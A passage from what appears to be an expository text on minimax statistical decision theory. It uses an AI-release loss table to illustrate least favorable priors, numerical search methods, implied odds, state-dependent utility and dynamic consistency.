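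*Minimax Estimation* uses the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and it acts roughly like a + b earlier runs of which a raised an alarm. Under squared error the Bayes estimate is the mean of θ given the data, which is (X + a)/(n + a + b). Its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias:

[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)².

Multiplying out the numerator gives

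a² + [n − 2a(a + b)]θ + [(a + b)² − n]θ².

For the risk to be constant, both square brackets must be zero. The second requires a + b = √n, and the first then requires a = √n/2, so b is √n/2 as well. The least favorable prior is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), and the minimax estimator is

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n),

with a risk of 1/(4(1 + √n)²) whatever θ is. The usual estimate, the sample mean X/n, has a risk of θ(1 − θ)/n, which is largest at θ = 1/2.

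| | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Least favorable prior | Beta(1, 1), which is uniform | Beta(5, 5) |
| Minimax estimator | (X + 1)/6 | (X + 5)/110 |
| Its risk at every θ | 0.0278 | 0.00207 |
| Largest risk of the sample mean | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| The sample mean has lower risk when θ is | below 0.13 or above 0.87 | below 0.29 or above 0.71 |

With four runs, the minimax estimator reduces the worst-case risk by more than half and has a higher risk than the sample mean only near the ends of the interval. With 100 runs, it reduces the worst-case risk by only 17% and has a higher risk than the sample mean over more than half of the interval. If the true rate is 0.9, for example, the sample mean's risk is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax estimator. Most statisticians don't choose the minimax estimator here.

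The prior also changes with n. It puts 20% of its probability on rates between 0.4 and 0.6 when n is 4, about 47% when n is 100, and about 96% when n is 10,000. The sample mean is least accurate near 1/2, and as the sample grows Nature has to concentrate the prior there to make the expected error as large as possible. Planning to run the safety test more often wouldn't change anyone's opinion of it in this way, which bears on whether such priors can be beliefs.

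The least favorable prior is also not unique. *Minimax Estimation* points out that the Bayes estimate depends on the prior only through its first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ², ..., θⁿ⁺¹). For n = 4, a prior with probability 4/9 on θ = 0.5 and 5/18 on each of 0.113 and 0.887 has the same first five moments as the uniform prior, so it gives the same estimator, (X + 1)/6, and is just as unfavorable.

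The choice of loss matters here, as it did in the release table. Dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ) gives more weight to errors when θ is near 0 or 1. Under this loss, the sample mean has a constant risk of 1/n and is the unique minimax estimator, and the uniform prior is least favorable for every n.

The constant-risk method gives an exact formula for every sample size, but only if the chosen family happens to contain a suitable prior. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) uses it to estimate the frequency of a gene variant in a population. The method gives a minimax estimator under squared error and under a weighted version of it. It gives none under another loss function, and the paper drops that loss from its later analysis.

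### Linear programming

For a finite table there is no need to guess. Let Rᵢⱼ be the risk of rule i in state j. The developer chooses a probability qᵢ for each rule, together with a number v, to

minimize v
subject to Σᵢ qᵢRᵢⱼ ≤ v for every state j, Σᵢ qᵢ = 1, and every qᵢ ≥ 0.

Nature chooses a probability pⱼ for each state, together with a number u, to

maximize u
subject to Σⱼ pⱼRᵢⱼ ≥ u for every rule i, Σⱼ pⱼ = 1, and every pⱼ ≥ 0.

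These are *linear programs*, meaning that the goal and constraints are linear, and standard software solves them exactly up to rounding. Each is the *dual* of the other, so they have the same optimal value. In the release table, the developer's constraints are 40(1 − q) ≤ v and 100q ≤ v, and Nature's are 100p ≥ u and 40(1 − p) ≥ u. The solutions are q = 2/7, p = 2/7 and u = v = 200/7.

It is enough to solve one of the two, because the software also reports a multiplier for each constraint, and these multipliers solve the other program. This gives the least favorable prior a concrete interpretation as a set of prices. The probability of a state is the rate at which the minimax value rises when every loss in that state rises. For example, adding 1 to both losses in the dangerous state raises the minimax value from 28.57 to 28.86, an increase of 2/7. (The rate holds only for small changes. The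 earlier addition of 60 was large enough to change the prior itself.)

The least favorable prior gives zero probability to any state whose constraint has slack. Suppose a system could also be "repairable", a state in which releasing has a loss of 50 and withholding has a loss of 10. Releasing with probability 2/7 has a risk of about 21.4 in that state, well below the minimax risk of 28.6. The minimax rule therefore doesn't change, and the new state gets zero probability.

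When several priors are least favorable, the software typically returns only one. With the staged release in the table, it might report p = 1/4 without indicating that p = 3/8 is also least favorable. To find the full range, one can fix u at 25 and run Nature's program twice more, once to minimize p and once to maximize it.

The main obstacle is the size of the problem. With 20 possible observations and two actions, there are more than a million rules that don't randomize. A better formulation uses the probability of each action after each observation as its variables. There are only 40 of these, and the risks are linear in them too. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for an exact solution with I rules and J states at roughly (1 + I + J) to the power 2.25. That is manageable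 for most tables, but many statistical problems have a continuum of states and so have no finite table.

### A continuous problem with a two-point prior

A least favorable prior can be simple even when the states form a continuum. In 1981 George Casella and William Strawderman studied the *bounded normal mean*. A single reading Y comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ between −m and m, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate.

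If m is small, the least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint of the interval, −m and m. Under this prior the Bayes estimate is m·tanh(mY), a smooth S-shaped function of the reading Y that stays between −m and m. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) gives 1.05674 as the largest m for which the two-point prior is least favorable.

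The saddle-point check shows where this threshold comes from. The estimator's risk must be at its highest at the two points that carry the probability, and the place to watch is the middle of the interval. Numerical integration gives:

| m | Risk at θ = ±m | Risk at θ = 0 | Does the two-point prior pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.394 | Yes |
| 1.05674 | 0.463 | 0.463 | Just |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 1.216 | No |

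At m = 1.5 the estimator tends to place θ near one end of the interval, so it does very badly if θ is 0. For comparison, reporting Y would have a risk of 1. This failure shows where the prior needs another point. The failed prior still gives a lower bound of 0.444 on the minimax value, and the best estimator of the form "Y times a constant" gives an upper bound of 0.692.

As m grows, the least favorable prior needs more points. Known arguments imply that their number grows at least in proportion to the width of the interval, and *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies sharper bounds. If θ can be any number, no single prior is least favorable, and only a sequence of ever wider priors can be least favorable, in the limit.

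### Searching numerically

For most values of m, there is no formula for the least favorable prior, so a computer has to find it. The usual approach is to fix a grid of states and search for the probabilities that maximize the smallest average risk any rule can achieve. For any one rule, the average risk is linear in the prior. The smallest average risk is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, and the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

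One of the oldest algorithms, *fictitious play*, lets the two players learn from each other. In each round, Nature picks the worst state for the average of the developer's choices so far, and the developer then picks the best action against the average of Nature's choices so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the two averages approach the value of the game. In the release table, starting from "release", some of the first ten rounds go as follows:

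| Round | Developer's release rate so far | Its worst-case risk | Nature's rate of "dangerous" so far | Smallest expected loss against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 30 | 3/4 | 10 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 34.3 | 3/7 | 22.9 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 36 | 3/10 | 28 |

The third column gives upper bounds on the minimax value, and the last column gives lower bounds. Neither improves in every round, so one keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far. After ten rounds these are 30 and 28, and the true value, 28.57, must lie between them. The search can stop when the gap is small enough for the purpose, and checking this doesn't require knowing the true value or trusting the algorithm.

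Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, use this method to choose between two medical or social treatments after a trial in which each patient either succeeds or fails. The states are pairs of success rates on a grid with steps of 0.001. With 300 patients per treatment, there are about 10 to the power 13,636 rules to consider, even after symmetry reduces the number. No computer could list them all, but it doesn't need to, because the best reply to any prior can be found directly with Bayes' theorem. For each possible trial result, the best reply is the treatment with the higher expected success rate.

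With five patients per treatment, picking the treatment with more successes has a worst-case expected loss of 0.0703 in success rate relative to the better treatment, if ties are broken in the simple way used as a starting point. After 150 rounds, the algorithm had produced a rule with a worst case of 0.054309, compared with the exact minimax value of 0.054308. With 200 patients per treatment, 2,000 rounds put the minimax value between 0.00836 and 0.00850. The algorithm gave recent rounds more weight than Robinson did, and it converged noticeably faster than with her equal weights.

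Fictitious play has no useful limit on its running time, and in some games it is very slow. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use an algorithm called Hedge, which does have such a limit. It keeps a weight on each of I rules, finds the worst state for the current mixture, and shrinks each rule's weight according to that rule's risk in that state. If no risk exceeds M, the average mixture is within ε of minimax after 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds. This limit is conservative, so Aradillas Fernández and colleagues suggest monitoring the gap and stopping early. For the release table and a tolerance of 2, the limit is 3,466 rounds, although fictitious play had reached a gap of 2 after ten.

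*Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) uses an algorithm related to Hedge to choose Nature's prior. When the bound m on the mean is between 1 and 4, the resulting estimator has a worst-case risk 6% to 18% below that of the best linear estimator. No estimator could reduce it by more than 20%. The computation took about 45 seconds on a personal computer at m = 1.6, where the reduction was largest, and two hours at m = 3.

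A search can also move the states themselves instead of fixing a grid. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, considers a trial that compares J treatments and proves that there is a least favorable prior on exactly J points, one for each treatment that might be best. The search then has very few numbers to find, but the problem is no longer concave. Joo reports many near-optimal points and restarts the search from many random positions.

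### How a wrong answer shows itself

Joo's theorem also implies that the minimax rule has the same risk at each of the J points, so one can test the search's output by comparing those risks. In an example with three treatments, one measured much less precisely than the others, the search returned probabilities of 0.249, 0.318 and 0.433, with the largest on the imprecise treatment. The risks at the three points were 0.524, 0.522 and 0.526. Differences that small are consistent with numerical error, whereas a risk of 0.6 at one of the points would have meant that the search had stopped in the wrong place. Equal risks are not sufficient, however. The two-point prior for m = 1.5 has equal risks at both of its points but is still wrong, because the risk is higher at a point it leaves out. One therefore has to check the risk at every state, including those with no probability.

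An error that is harder to notice is trusting the Bayes rule for a nearly correct prior. In the release table, p = 0.28 is close to 2/7, and its smallest expected loss of 28 is within 0.6 of the maximum. But its only Bayes rule is to always release, which has a worst-case loss of 100. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that this also happens in practice, when a policymaker must decide whether to adopt a policy after an experiment on a somewhat different population. The minimax regret is exactly 1.5. Their search over priors on about 50,000 points found one with a value of 1.451, within their tolerance of 0.15. The Bayes rule for that prior adopts the policy whenever the estimated effect is positive or zero, and its worst-case regret is 1.744.

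This matters because a common method in econometrics, usually credited to Gary Chamberlain, is to compute an approximately least favorable prior and report its Bayes rule. Randomizing equally among the Bayes rules from all rounds of the search fixes the problem, since it does come within the tolerance. In the release table, those rules are a mixture of "release" and "withhold" in proportions that approach 2/7 and 5/7.

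Computing the worst-case risk of the final rule exposes either mistake if the computation covers every state, but a grid skips the states between its points. With 300 patients per treatment, Guggenberger and Huang report a worst-case regret of 0.006939 for their rule, slightly below the known minimax value of 0.006940. No rule can have a worst-case regret below the minimax value, so the difference must come from rounding or from a worse state between grid points.

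The discrepancy is harmless there, but in a new problem nobody knows the right answer in advance. A bound on how fast the risk can change between neighboring states limits the error a grid can introduce. For the bounded normal mean, Montiel Olea and Zubova prove that the risk of any sensible estimator changes by at most 3m² + 4m per unit of θ. This rate is 7 when m is 1, so a grid with a spacing of 0.001 can understate the worst case by at most 0.0035. *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (2026) uses a similar bound and adds an allowance for numerical integration errors. The resulting upper and lower bounds are rigorous for the whole interval, even though the computer checked only finitely many points.

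## Reading the implied odds

With only two actions and two states, the sizes of the two possible mistakes are enough to find the odds a choice implies, without a search algorithm.

### Break-even odds

Let h be the loss from withholding a controllable system and d the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing has an expected loss of pd, and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − p)h. The two are equal when

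p/(1 − p) = h/d.

The left side is the odds of danger, so the break-even odds are h to d. In the release table they are 40 to 100, or 2 to 5. The corresponding probability of danger is h/(h + d), which is again 2/7.

If the right action also carries a loss, h is the extra loss from withholding rather than releasing when the system is controllable, and d is the extra loss from releasing rather than withholding when it is dangerous.

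Medical researchers use the same formula in the other direction. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* considers a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at his threshold are 20 to 80, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In scoring a diagnostic test for him, the method therefore subtracts a quarter as much for each unnecessary biopsy as it adds for each cancer found.

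People with different thresholds need different scores. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* deals with patients who might skip a heart scan and go straight to an invasive examination of their arteries. It calculates the benefit of its model at thresholds from 0 to 0.95. At a threshold of 5%, missing one patient who should have gone straight to the examination counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals, and at 30% it counts as much as about 2.3.

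The man considering a biopsy knows the probability, so we can infer his losses from his choice. When a developer publishes a loss table and then withholds, we already know the losses and can infer something about the probability.

### Higher stakes, lower odds

Suppose the developer decides that releasing a dangerous system would be ten times as bad as first thought, and raises d from 100 to 1,000. The least favorable probability of danger falls from 2/7 to 40/1,040, or 1/26, even though the developer has learned nothing about whether this system is dangerous.

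| Loss from releasing a dangerous system (h = 40) | Break-even odds of danger | Least favorable p | Minimax risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 5 | 0.286 | 28.6 |
| 200 | 1 to 5 | 0.167 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 25 | 0.038 | 38.5 |
| 39,960 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 | 39.96 |

It is easy to get the direction of this effect wrong. One might expect somebody who plans for a worse catastrophe to be acting as if the catastrophe were more likely, but the least favorable prior moves the other way. If p stayed at 2/7 when d rose to 1,000, the developer would simply withhold, for an expected loss of 40 × 5/7, or 28.6. Nature can do more damage by making danger rarer, since withholding is then more often a waste. This works until p reaches 1/26, where releasing becomes just as good as withholding and the expected loss is 38.5. (Infinite d needs separate treatment.)

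This prior comes from the stakes and uses no evidence about the system. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe least favorable priors in general as "specific to the decision problem at hand", because they depend on the criterion and on which rules are available. In one of their examples, a trial assigns each of 1,100 patients to one of two treatments by a coin toss, and the aim is to minimize the worst-case regret from choosing a treatment afterwards. More than one prior is least favorable, but all of them put their whole probability on states in which the two success rates differ by about 0.023. Anyone can calculate that figure without knowing what the treatments are.

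### One choice gives a bound

Withholding is a Bayes rule for every p of at least 2/7, so a developer who withholds reveals only a lower bound, and p could be 0.3 or 0.99. Releasing reveals only an upper bound. A developer who tosses a suitably weighted coin between the two actions reveals that p is exactly 2/7, and one who picks the staged release, with a loss of 25, reveals that p is between 1/4 and 3/8.

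The bound also gets weaker as the stakes rise. At d = 1,000, withholding implies only that p is at least 1/26. At d = 39,960, the bound falls to 0.001, which is the estimate Lohn cites for a group of skeptics about AI catastrophe. So someone can want to withhold a system without thinking catastrophe likely. They can even agree with the skeptics about the probability if they think a catastrophe would be about a thousand times as bad as a needless delay.

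Further choices can narrow the range. Suppose the developer withholds the system on the release table but would release it if better monitoring reduced d to 60. The odds of danger are at least 40 to 100 and at most 40 to 60, so p is between 2/7 and 2/5.

A developer who picks whichever of the two actions has the smaller worst case would never give that pair of answers. This developer withholds whenever d is greater than h and releases whenever it is smaller. Only one probability fits the whole pattern, and that is p = 1/2. On tables of this form, then, refusing to name a probability and comparing worst cases amounts to the same policy as treating danger as an even chance. (The match breaks down once there is a third action, or once the developer may randomize.)

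### A harm that nobody can avoid

On the original release table, the least favorable prior sits at the lower edge of the range of priors that make withholding optimal. An unavoidable harm can move it a long way from that edge. Suppose again that a dangerous system brings an extra harm whatever the developer does, this time of 50:

| | Controllable | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | 150 |
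| **Withhold** | 40 | 50 |

As with the earlier harm of 60, the minimax rule under plain loss is to withhold, and the least favorable prior is p = 1, where the smallest expected loss reaches 50.

Withholding doesn't imply that the developer is certain of danger. At p = 1/2, for example, withholding has an expected loss of 45 and releasing has one of 75, so withholding is better. But p = 1/2 isn't least favorable, because 45 is less than 50.

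A *rationalizing prior* is any prior under which the chosen rule is a Bayes rule. For withholding, every p from 2/7 up is a rationalizing prior, with or without the extra harm. When the game against Nature has a solution, every least favorable prior is a rationalizing prior for the minimax rule, but many rationalizing priors are not least favorable. One needs the whole set of rationalizing priors to find out what odds a choice commits someone to.

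Varying the size of the unavoidable harm shows how unreliable the least favorable prior is for this purpose:

| Unavoidable harm if dangerous | Minimax rule by plain loss | Least favorable p | Rationalizing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release with probability 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 only |
| 39 | Release with probability 1/140 | 2/7 | 2/7 only |
| 40 | Withhold | Anything from 2/7 to 1 | 2/7 to 1 |
| 50 | Withhold | 1 | 2/7 to 1 |

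Between 39 and 41, the minimax rule changes only slightly, from withholding almost always to withholding always, but the least favorable probability jumps from 2/7 to 1.

### Loss against regret

Converting losses to regret removes the extra harm and restores the original release table, so the least favorable prior under minimax regret is still p = 2/7. The minimax regret rule is to release with probability 2/7, or to withhold if the developer is not allowed to randomize.

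The two criteria can thus recommend different rules, yet both recommend Bayes rules. Lim and Park show why with a short piece of algebra. Let m(θ) be the smallest risk that any rule could achieve in state θ. The regret of a rule δ in that state is R(θ, δ) − m(θ), so its average regret under a prior π is

r(π, δ) − Σ π(θ)m(θ).

The sum on the right depends on the prior and the states but not on the rule. For any fixed prior, subtracting it from every rule's expected loss leaves their order unchanged. With the unavoidable harm of 50 and p = 1/2, the sum is 25, so expected losses of 75 for releasing and 45 for withholding become expected regrets of 50 and 20.

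A rule that minimizes average regret under some prior therefore also minimizes average loss under that prior. If the game has a solution, the minimax regret rule and the minimax loss rule are each a Bayes rule against its own least favorable prior.

The disagreement arises because Nature chooses the prior, and the unavoidable loss of 50 affects that choice. Under plain loss, Nature can collect the 50 more often by putting more weight on the dangerous state. Regret subtracts the 50, so the extra weight no longer brings Nature that gain.

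A reader can therefore find the implied odds from a loss table by subtracting the smallest loss in each column from every entry in that column, taking h and d from the result, and reporting the range of p for which the choice is optimal. A given choice implies the same range whether the person minimized worst-case loss or worst-case regret.

### Only the products show

All of this takes the losses as known. Suppose instead that an outsider sees only what the developer does, and has to work out both the probability and the losses. Four developers agree that h is 40 but disagree about everything else:

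| Probability of danger | Odds of danger | Loss from releasing a dangerous system | Odds times loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 1 to 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/11 | 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/1,001 | 1 to 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

All four developers withhold, since 100 is more than 40. They would also agree about whether to follow a safety test, and about any other option whose loss in the dangerous state grows in the same proportion from one developer to the next. In an expected loss, a state's probability is only a weight on the losses in that state, so doubling all those losses and halving the weight leaves every expected loss unchanged. Dividing the new weights by their sum makes them add up to one again without affecting any comparison. For example, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 become 1/2 and 1/4, and then 2/3 and 1/3.

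Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general version. If a person's choices maximize expected utility under probabilities pᵢ that are all above zero, they also do so under any other probabilities qᵢ that are all above zero, once the utilities in each state i are multiplied by pᵢ/qᵢ. Every option's expected utility stays the same because qᵢ × (pᵢ/qᵢ) = pᵢ. The same choices are thus compatible with every prior that has no zeros, including one that treats all the states as equally likely.

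Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pressed this difficulty in 1990, and Baccelli uses a version of their argument with two currencies. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a dollar if an event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. The event appears to have a probability of 1/2. But suppose a dollar will be worth one crown if the event happens and half a crown if it doesn't. The person is then indifferent between one crown if it happens and half a crown if it doesn't, so someone who keeps accounts in crowns will infer a probability of 1/3 from the same preferences. Each inference assumes that its own currency has the same value to the person whether or not the event happens, and bets in either currency can't show which assumption is right.

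Savage's theorem, the best-known derivation of a prior from a person's preferences, does give a unique probability for each event. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness to an unstated assumption that a given outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms don't imply this, and no choice could confirm it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) reaches a similar result for utilities that may also depend on what would have happened under another decision. If people compare options only within each state, their choices reveal neither the probabilities nor the utilities. Multiplying all the utilities in one state by a constant changes the implied odds, but adding a constant to them doesn't, just as the unavoidable harm of 50 didn't change the break-even point.

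### Rubin's weights

The statistician Herman Rubin built this limitation into the foundations of the theory. *Prior Bayes* (Rubin, 2011) dates the main result to 1947, although the full paper appeared only in 1987. According to *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991), Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behavior and used the weakest axioms he could. The attempt "failed" in the sense that the axioms led back to Bayesian behavior.

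Rubin starts from choices among actions and random mixtures of them. A few consistency conditions give a utility function for each state. For choices made when the state is unknown, Rubin adds an axiom equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle (roughly, that states in which two options have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them). The overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities for the separate states, or an integral if there are infinitely many. Someone who meets these conditions therefore acts exactly like a Bayesian, but the weights need not be probabilities.

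This is because each state's utility function has its own arbitrary unit. Multiplying the function by 3 describes the same choices within that state, but the state's weight must then fall to a third. Wechsler reports Rubin's comparison, in which going from a known state to an unknown one is formally like going from one person to a group. There is no general way to compare one person's utility scale with another's, and nobody would call the weights on people in *Complete Class* degrees of belief either.

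Rubin nicknamed one of the consistency conditions the "nature isn't against you" axiom. It requires that if chance decides which of several problems a person will face, the person should choose in each problem as if it were the only one. Minimax violates this axiom. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the developer faces the release table or has no decision to make and loses 100 if the system is controllable and 0 if it is dangerous. If the developer plans before the toss, releasing has a risk of 50 in both states, and withholding has a risk of 70 if the system is controllable and 0 if it is dangerous. The minimax rule is now to always release, although for the release table alone it is to release only 2/7 of the time.

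A committed minimax planner can therefore reject Rubin's axioms and with them Rubin's weights. Any particular choice still has a prior that rationalizes it, because the complete class theorem requires only that the choice be admissible.

### Fixing the losses separately

We often know something about losses from other sources. Separating losses from probabilities also matters in practice, because different people may supply them. In medicine, for instance, a doctor estimates the probability of a disease and the patient decides how bad each outcome would be.

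One way to compare the two losses is to use gambles with agreed chances. If a developer is indifferent between the loss h from withholding a good system and a 40% chance of the loss d from releasing a dangerous one, then h is 0.4 times d. This assumes that both outcomes would be as bad in the gamble as in the real decision, which Savage's axioms leave open.

Even with that assumption, a limited number of choices may not provide much information. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested a statistical model meant for judging decision-makers, including language models, by the consistency of their choices. With choices under uncertainty alone, a wide range of beliefs and utilities fitted about equally well, because changes in one could offset changes in the other. Adding gambles with known chances determines the utilities in principle, but at realistic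 sample sizes it narrowed their estimated range by less than 1% compared with the same total number of choices under uncertainty.

Another method uses actions that change the probability of a state. Suppose safety training would reduce the probability of danger by one percentage point but make a controllable system slightly less useful. Suppose also that the first two developers in the table of four will release the system regardless. The one with p = 1/2 and d = 100 gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from the training and bears the loss of usefulness with probability 0.51, so it will accept a loss of up to about 2.0. The one with p = 1/3 and d = 200 gains 2 and bears the loss with probability 0.68, so it will accept up to about 3.0. The two developers, who were indistinguishable before, now behave differently, provided that they agree on what the training achieves.

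The economist Jacques Drèze concluded in 1961 that a probability can be defined precisely only when the decision-maker chooses it. Baccelli argues that influence over the state is sufficient for this but not necessary, because people who don't maximize expected utility can reveal more about their beliefs than people who do. Instead of relying on choices alone, others ask people what they believe.

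Minimax choices, for example, reveal more about the losses than a Bayesian's choices do. If the losses in the dangerous state double and the weight on that state halves, a Bayesian's choices stay the same, but the minimax probability of release in the release table falls from 2/7 to 1/6. Someone who knows that the developer is following minimax can therefore work out the ratio of h to d from how often the developer would release.

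The identification problem is a weaker defense for a minimax planner than for an ordinary Bayesian, who can say that the outsider guessed the losses wrongly and so inferred the wrong odds. A minimax planner has to compare losses across states to apply the criterion at all. Withholding has the smaller worst case only because a loss of 40 in the controllable state is less than a loss of 100 in the dangerous one. The planner may revise the loss table, but whichever version they use to defend withholding also determines the lowest odds of danger at which withholding is the better choice.

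## Whether implied odds are beliefs

In the release table, a developer who withholds the system acts as if the odds of danger were at least 2 to 5, but doesn't necessarily believe that they are. A belief about the system should stay the same when only the list of options changes, and it should respond to evidence. But the odds implied by a minimax choice can change when a new option is added, and a developer who reapplies minimax after every observation never learns from the evidence.

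### A test that nobody has run yet

Suppose a free test becomes available before the decision. It flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of controllable ones, so it misses more dangerous systems than the earlier safety test but raises fewer false alarms.

| Rule | Risk if controllable | Risk if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 | 100 |
| Always withhold | 40 | 0 |
| Withhold on a flag, otherwise release | 4 | 20 |
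| Withhold on a flag, otherwise release with probability 5/7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The last row is the minimax rule. If the developer withholds on a flag and releases with probability b after a clear result, the risk is 40 − 36b in the controllable state and 20b in the dangerous one. These risks are equal at b = 5/7.

The rule tosses a coin after a clear result, which is optimal only for someone who is indifferent between releasing and withholding. The odds of danger at that point must therefore be the break-even odds, 2 to 5. A clear result comes from 20% of dangerous systems and 90% of controllable ones, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 2/9. The odds before the test must have been 2/5 × 9/2, or 9 to 5. This gives the least favorable prior, p = 9/14 (about 0.64), which is the only prior that makes the rule optimal.

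Without the test, the minimax rule is optimal only if the prior probability of danger is 2/7. Making the test available raises this implied probability from 0.29 to 0.64, although nobody has run the test. The earlier safety test raised it to 0.76. If these numbers were beliefs, the developer could become more worried about the system just by learning which tests are available.

A developer who really thought that p was 2/7 would respond to the offer differently, by planning to release after every clear result. Their expected loss would be 8.6, compared with 14.3 for the minimax rule. They would also expect a flag 30% of the time, which would raise p to 0.76, and a clear result 70% of the time, which would lower it to 0.08. The weighted average of those two values is still 2/7, so planning to run the test gives a Bayesian no reason to change their estimate in advance.

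The implied odds change because the least favorable prior is the one that maximizes the expected loss of the best available rule, and the test adds new rules. For the same reason, the prior for a test's detection rate depended on the number of planned runs, and the least favorable odds of danger fell when the stakes rose.

The conflict is milder for a developer who never randomizes. Without the test, this developer withholds, which is consistent with any p of at least 2/7. With the test, the developer follows its result, which is consistent with any p from 1/21 to 9/14. A single belief, with p between 2/7 and 9/14, would explain both choices. But this developer also has a problem once the test result is known.

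### After a clear result

Suppose the test comes back clear. Under the plan, the developer then releases the system with probability 5/7. But suppose the developer applies minimax from scratch at this point. The system could still be either controllable or dangerous, and the losses are the same as before, so the minimax choice is to release with probability 2/7. The developer would no longer want to carry out the original plan.

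The same problem arises after a flag. The plan is to withhold, but applying minimax again gives release with probability 2/7. Someone who always reapplies minimax therefore releases with probability 2/7 whatever the result. Their worst-case risk is 28.6, twice that of the plan and no better than with no test. For a developer who doesn't randomize, reapplying minimax after a clear result reverses the plan outright, from releasing to withholding, because the worst case is 100 for releasing and 40 for withholding.

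Lim and Park call a criterion *dynamically consistent* if the action the best plan prescribes for each observation is still the best action after that observation arrives. Bayes rules have this property. For minimax, it is not obvious what "the best action" means after the data arrive. Before the test, the 80% and 10% are part of each rule's risk. Afterwards, the minimax developer would need a prior to use them in Bayes' theorem, and doesn't have one.

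Lim and Park show that a developer who keeps every possible prior and updates each one learns nothing from an observation that was possible in every state. For instance, a prior of about 0.976 becomes p = 0.9 after a clear result. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 comes from updating some other one, and 0 and 1 themselves don't change. Updating the set of all priors therefore gives back the same set.

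The developer could stick to the plan, perhaps by giving it to an outside auditor with the power to enforce it. That would preserve the guarantee of 14.3, which holds only for the plan as a whole. But people sometimes abandon such plans. Lim and Park mention a regulator that publishes its conditions for approving drugs, receives trial data that meet all of them, and rejects the drug anyway.

### Updating the least favorable prior

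The developer could also keep to the plan by treating the least favorable prior as a belief from the start. If p starts at 9/14, a clear result lowers it to 2/7. Releasing and withholding then have equal expected losses, so releasing with probability 5/7 is as good as any other choice. A flag raises p to about 0.94, which makes withholding clearly better.

Lim and Park prove that if a rule is minimax, by plain loss or by regret, the action it prescribes after each observation has the smallest expected loss under the updated version of any least favorable prior for that criterion, except possibly when the prior gave that observation zero probability. If another action did better for some of the other observations, the developer could switch to it for those observations and leave the rest of the plan alone. This would lower the average loss under the prior, but the minimax rule already has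 the lowest average loss under it.

The same argument shows that an ordinary Bayesian keeps to their plans. But a Bayesian starts with a prior and could use it in any other decision about the same system, while the minimax planner derives a prior from the problem and may find it useless for the next one. Lim and Park therefore describe their result as a rationalization of the later choice, and they add that the updated prior need not match what the planner believes.

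They use the least favorable prior as a diagnostic instead. If the minimax rule prescribes an action that a sensible person would resist after seeing the data, one can update the prior on the data and check whether the result reasonably describes the remaining uncertainty. It might for the release table, since a developer could well think that p is 2/7 after a clear result, but in some other problems it does not.

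### Stoye's patients

The economist Jörg Stoye gave an example in 2009 that uses the coin-toss trial of 1,100 patients mentioned earlier. Suppose that 1,000 patients happen to get treatment A, of whom 550 recover, and 100 get treatment B, of whom 99 recover. The minimax-regret rule chooses A, even though A's success rate is 55% and B's is 99%.

The rule amounts to counting votes. Each recovery on B or failure on A is a vote for B, and each recovery on A or failure on B is a vote for A. B gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and A gets 550 + 1 = 551, so the rule chooses A.

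This rule is more reasonable than it looks, because before the trial it guarantees an expected success rate within about half a percentage point of the better treatment's. Each patient is equally likely to get either treatment, so the chance that a patient votes for B is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is B's true success rate minus A's. The chance of choosing the worse treatment therefore depends on the gap between the two rates, not on the rates themselves. The regret is the size of the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. If the gap is small, a mistake lowers the success rate only slightly, and if it is large, a mistake is very unlikely. With 1,100 patients, the regret is highest at a gap of about 0.023, where it is roughly 0.005.

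Every least favorable prior fixes the size of the gap at 0.023, because regret peaks there. Stoye had discussed one such prior, and Lim and Park extended the argument to all of them by proving that regret has only one peak. Someone who updates any of these priors on the trial therefore remains certain that the size of the gap is 0.023. The trial's estimate is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.019. That is more than 20 standard errors from 0.023, so it is hard to imagine anyone believing the gap is that small after seeing the data.

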